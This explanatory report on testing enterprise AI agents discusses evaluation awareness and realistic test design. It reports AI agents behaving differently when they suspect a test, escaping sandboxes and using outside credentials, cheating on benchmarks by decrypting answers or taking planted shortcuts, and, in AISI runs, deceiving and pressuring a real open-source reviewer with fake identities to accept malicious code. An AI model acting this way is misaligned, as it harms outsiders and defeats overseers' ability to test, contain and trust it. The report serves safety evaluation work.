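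Unlike access controls, much of the friction in enterprise software wasn't designed to keep intruders out and may do little to hinder them. An agent that has to pay Norvik Tools can fail by choosing the wrong one of its two records, but a thief who wants the company's data can copy both. An undocumented rule that puts an invoice back on hold doesn't protect the rest of the database.

Old systems can make attacks harder or easier. An unusual program with no manual may confuse an agent that has never seen anything like it. But known flaws stay unfixed if the manufacturer has stopped issuing security updates, and an old program may keep poor records of who used it. AISI recommends regular updates, strong access controls and thorough logging, all of which are harder to implement on a system that people are afraid to change. Zero Energy contained no old systems, and none of these experiments compared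 the same network with and without them, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

Friction still stops some real attempts, particularly when it raises the attacker's chance of being caught. In the example of 1,000 companies, suppose the 980 well-protected ones detect the attack and each detection costs the attacker $2,000 in lost accounts and equipment. The attacker's total cost rises from $170,000 to $2.13 million, or about $107,000 per break-in. That would deter an attacker who expects to earn $50,000 from each break-in, though perhaps not a hostile government.

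Delay also helps defenders by giving them more time to notice an attack. If a security team has a 50% chance of detecting an intruder in each 12-hour period, the chance that an attack lasting $t$ hours goes unnoticed is $0.5^{t/12}$. At the median times from Zero Energy, that chance would be 41% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 9% for GPT-6 Astra. In the company exercise, the AI defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three. The same slowdown would reduce GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of going unnoticed to 7%. The 50% is invented, and detection only helps if somebody then stops the attack.

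The Last Ones has no defenders, so setting off alarms carries no penalty. Noisy behaviour in that test therefore doesn't show that a model would be noisy in a real attack. A better test would tell the model to avoid detection, end the run when the security team would have intervened, and record the time to that point.

Delay also protects less as models get faster. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the same range in little more than a third of the time its predecessor needed. A security team that reads its alerts once a day might have caught most attacks at the older model's speed, but at the newer model's speed many would be over before anyone looked.

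## How realistic tests affect model behaviour and containment

In a cyber range, the tester tells the model to attack, so the result shows what the model can do. A company that lets an agent into its accounts also needs to know what the agent tends to do when nobody has asked it to break a rule.

Suppose purchasing software blocks an agent from releasing an invoice, and the agent then finds an administrator's password in a shared folder. Almost any current agent could use the password, and one successful run is enough to prove that it can. Its tendency to do so is the share of such runs in which it uses the password, and that share changes with the circumstances. A rate measured in a test therefore predicts behaviour at work only if the agent faces similar situations there and treats them the same way.

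A tidy test can mislead because it contains no obstacles. If the agent's account can do everything, the software never blocks it, and 1,000 test runs will show no password misuse. But if a real company's software blocked one task in five, and the agent used a forbidden password in 5% of the blocked tasks, it would break the rules about ten times in 1,000 tasks.

A tidy test may also be easy to recognise. Test recognition is a model's awareness or suspicion that it is being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use.

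### Models that suspect a test

In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) reported in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

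Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. When the UK's AISI tested a pre-release version, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Anthropic also looked for signs of test recognition in the models' internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed transcripts of behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how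 awareness changed those choices, so readers can't tell whether the models behave better or worse in tests than elsewhere.

The missing estimate greatly affects how to interpret the 3.1%. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3.1% of scenarios overall, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of scenarios, it misbehaves in about 5% of the others. If it suspects a test in 96%, it misbehaves in about 78% of the others. This calculation is a worst case and combines percentages from different tests. A model can also consider that it might be in a test and still behave as usual. But the more often a model suspects a test, the less its good behaviour in tests reveals about how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

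In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The Fable 5.2 result probably applies to Mythos 5.2 too, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

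The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had unintentional flaws. That fits the suspicion that the model has mainly become better at recognising planted temptations.

Models can also behave worse in tests. In a larger study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six OpenAI models they examined handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks less well in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the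 models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

These findings may be compatible, because the line in peralice's experiment mentioned that the benchmark measures behaviour, which also gave Fable 5.2 a good hint about the objective. If so, testers should worry more about what an agent thinks a test is for than about whether it suspects one.

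Test recognition can also distort measures of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a public benchmark of web research and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained that way is not evidence of research skill. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated.

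### Whether realism lowers test recognition

Researchers have tried to make tests harder to recognise by changing the wording, the source of the tasks or the whole environment. Xiong (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to score how test-like each prompt seemed to the model. A language model then rewrote the prompts to resemble real use without changing the task. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* reports that deception fell by about 25% and refusals rose by about 13% with the rewritten prompts. The models' behaviour changed more when the probe score changed more, which supports the view that realism caused the shift. However, rewording can also alter behaviour for other reasons, as the reliability experiments with reworded instructions showed.

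Ivanov and Africa (2026) developed LURE, a method for building realistic tests of behaviour such as sabotage and flattery. They measure realism by how often the tested model mentions an evaluation and how likely a second model thinks it is that a given log comes from one. Logs from LURE tests were much harder to tell from real use than logs from common benchmarks, and were nearly as realistic as real conversations. They recommend publishing a realism score with every result. A company could run a similar check by mixing logs from its test bed with logs from its working agent and asking a model to tell them apart.

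The most direct approach starts from real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The new models identified these conversations as tests about as often as models in real use identified theirs as tests, and far less often than models identified traditional tests.

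Simulated deployment also predicted behaviour fairly well. It got the direction of change right for 12 of the 13 kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half after a release, compared with seven for a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. However, it was no better overall at predicting rates for GPT-5.4 than assuming they would stay the same as the previous model's. In the worst case, the researchers forecast 1.7 instances of one kind of cheating per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

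Williams and colleagues trace most of the large forecasting errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This should concern enterprise testers because an accounts agent depends on its tools far more than a chatbot does. The main experiments also excluded business customers and regenerated only one reply per conversation, so they did not test how an agent behaves over a task with thirty steps and a refused payment. A company might get closer to real conditions by giving an agent recorded requests in a self-hosted copy of its software, which would supply consistent tool responses.

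None of this shows whether duplicate suppliers and missing manuals make it harder for an agent to tell that it is being tested. Years of untidy invoices probably help, but an agent that meets a duplicate record, a timeout, a hidden rule and a conveniently placed password in one small job may well conclude that somebody arranged them. Testers can reduce that risk by making obstacles only as frequent as they are in the company's own records and by including many tasks in which nothing goes wrong.

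### What agents do when something blocks them

An agent that meets an obstacle can report it, ask for access, look for another permitted route or exceed its authority. Agents never face this choice in tidy tests. Accidents during testing have shown that some models will exceed their authority.

AISI misconfigured one cyber test, making the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat until its attempts to reach the evaluation's infrastructure set off a security alert. The attempts did no damage and leaked no information. Current agents are poor at recognising impossible office tasks, so an enterprise test should record what an agent tries after it fails, as well as whether it gives up.

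Task length also matters, because an agent on a short task has few chances to meet an obstacle and few ways around it. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents and built new tests from the failures it had observed. OpenAI says tests are most useful when they match real deployment in the type and length of tasks. Improvements on the new tests carried over to safer behaviour in production, which is better evidence that the tests are realistic than a tester's impression that the tasks look natural.

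### Nineteen actions against real people and organisations

In July 2026, while comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, AISI ran a difficult challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access, as a real attacker would have, and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, discloses that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs.

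In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It used fake identities to pressure the project's reviewer, who refused to accept the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI considers this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only a person's caution had prevented it.

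Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs.

These rates are weak estimates of the models' tendencies because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and used accounts and files the first agent had left behind. Resetting a sandbox restores the software inside it, but not the websites an agent has changed. A live internet connection can therefore spoil the comparison between runs as well as endanger outsiders.

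Several of AISI's decisions contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. The instructions didn't rule out deceiving people online, and no system monitored the runs in real time. The actions began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the 28th. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, since they also went beyond their scope in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

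AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real. If an agent believes it is deceiving a fictional character, its behaviour is poor evidence of its willingness to deceive a real person, but a real person on the other end faces the same risk whatever the agent believes.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the real internet. Telling an agent that nothing is real may make it bolder when the isolation has failed, so such an instruction is no substitute for checking the connection.

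Finding such incidents afterwards is laborious. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but it missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its August 2026 Risk Report attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures of incidents in cyber tests.

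### Realism and isolation

A live connection makes a test more realistic because the agent can download tools, write to real people and receive unscripted answers, but it also means the agent's mistakes can affect those people. Enterprise testers can avoid much of this trade-off, because testing an accounts agent requires software that behaves like the company's but rarely requires access to the company's actual suppliers or bank.

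| Live connection | What could go wrong | Isolated substitute | What the substitute loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet | The agent acts against outsiders | A local copy of approved tools and websites | Anything the tester didn't anticipate |
| Company email | Suppliers receive false messages | A mail server inside the test bed | Unpredictable human replies |
| Bank payments | Money leaves the company | A mock bank that returns realistic confirmations | Undocumented quirks of the real service |
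| Real customer records | Personal data leaks | Invented or carefully masked records | Some of the original mess |

The substitutes can also make a test easier to recognise, since an agent may notice that every unfamiliar website is unreachable. But many real companies also restrict their servers' internet access, so a blocked website needn't look artificial if the rest of the network has ordinary restrictions. In the last stage before deployment, a company could allow a few specific live connections, have a person approve anything that leaves the test bed, and give the agent only accounts whose actions somebody can reverse.

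*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident and resumed most testing around the start of October. By then it had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed the design of its tests. Testers must now justify internet access each time. AISI has also added checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route, which should improve both safety and the measurements.

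OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now has no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast enough to interrupt a long attack, but an agent that makes a call every five seconds could make seven more, including a payment, before it stops. Halt orders therefore work best alongside limits on what each account can do.

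Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reports that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. It is unclear how far the Commission's powers extend. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).
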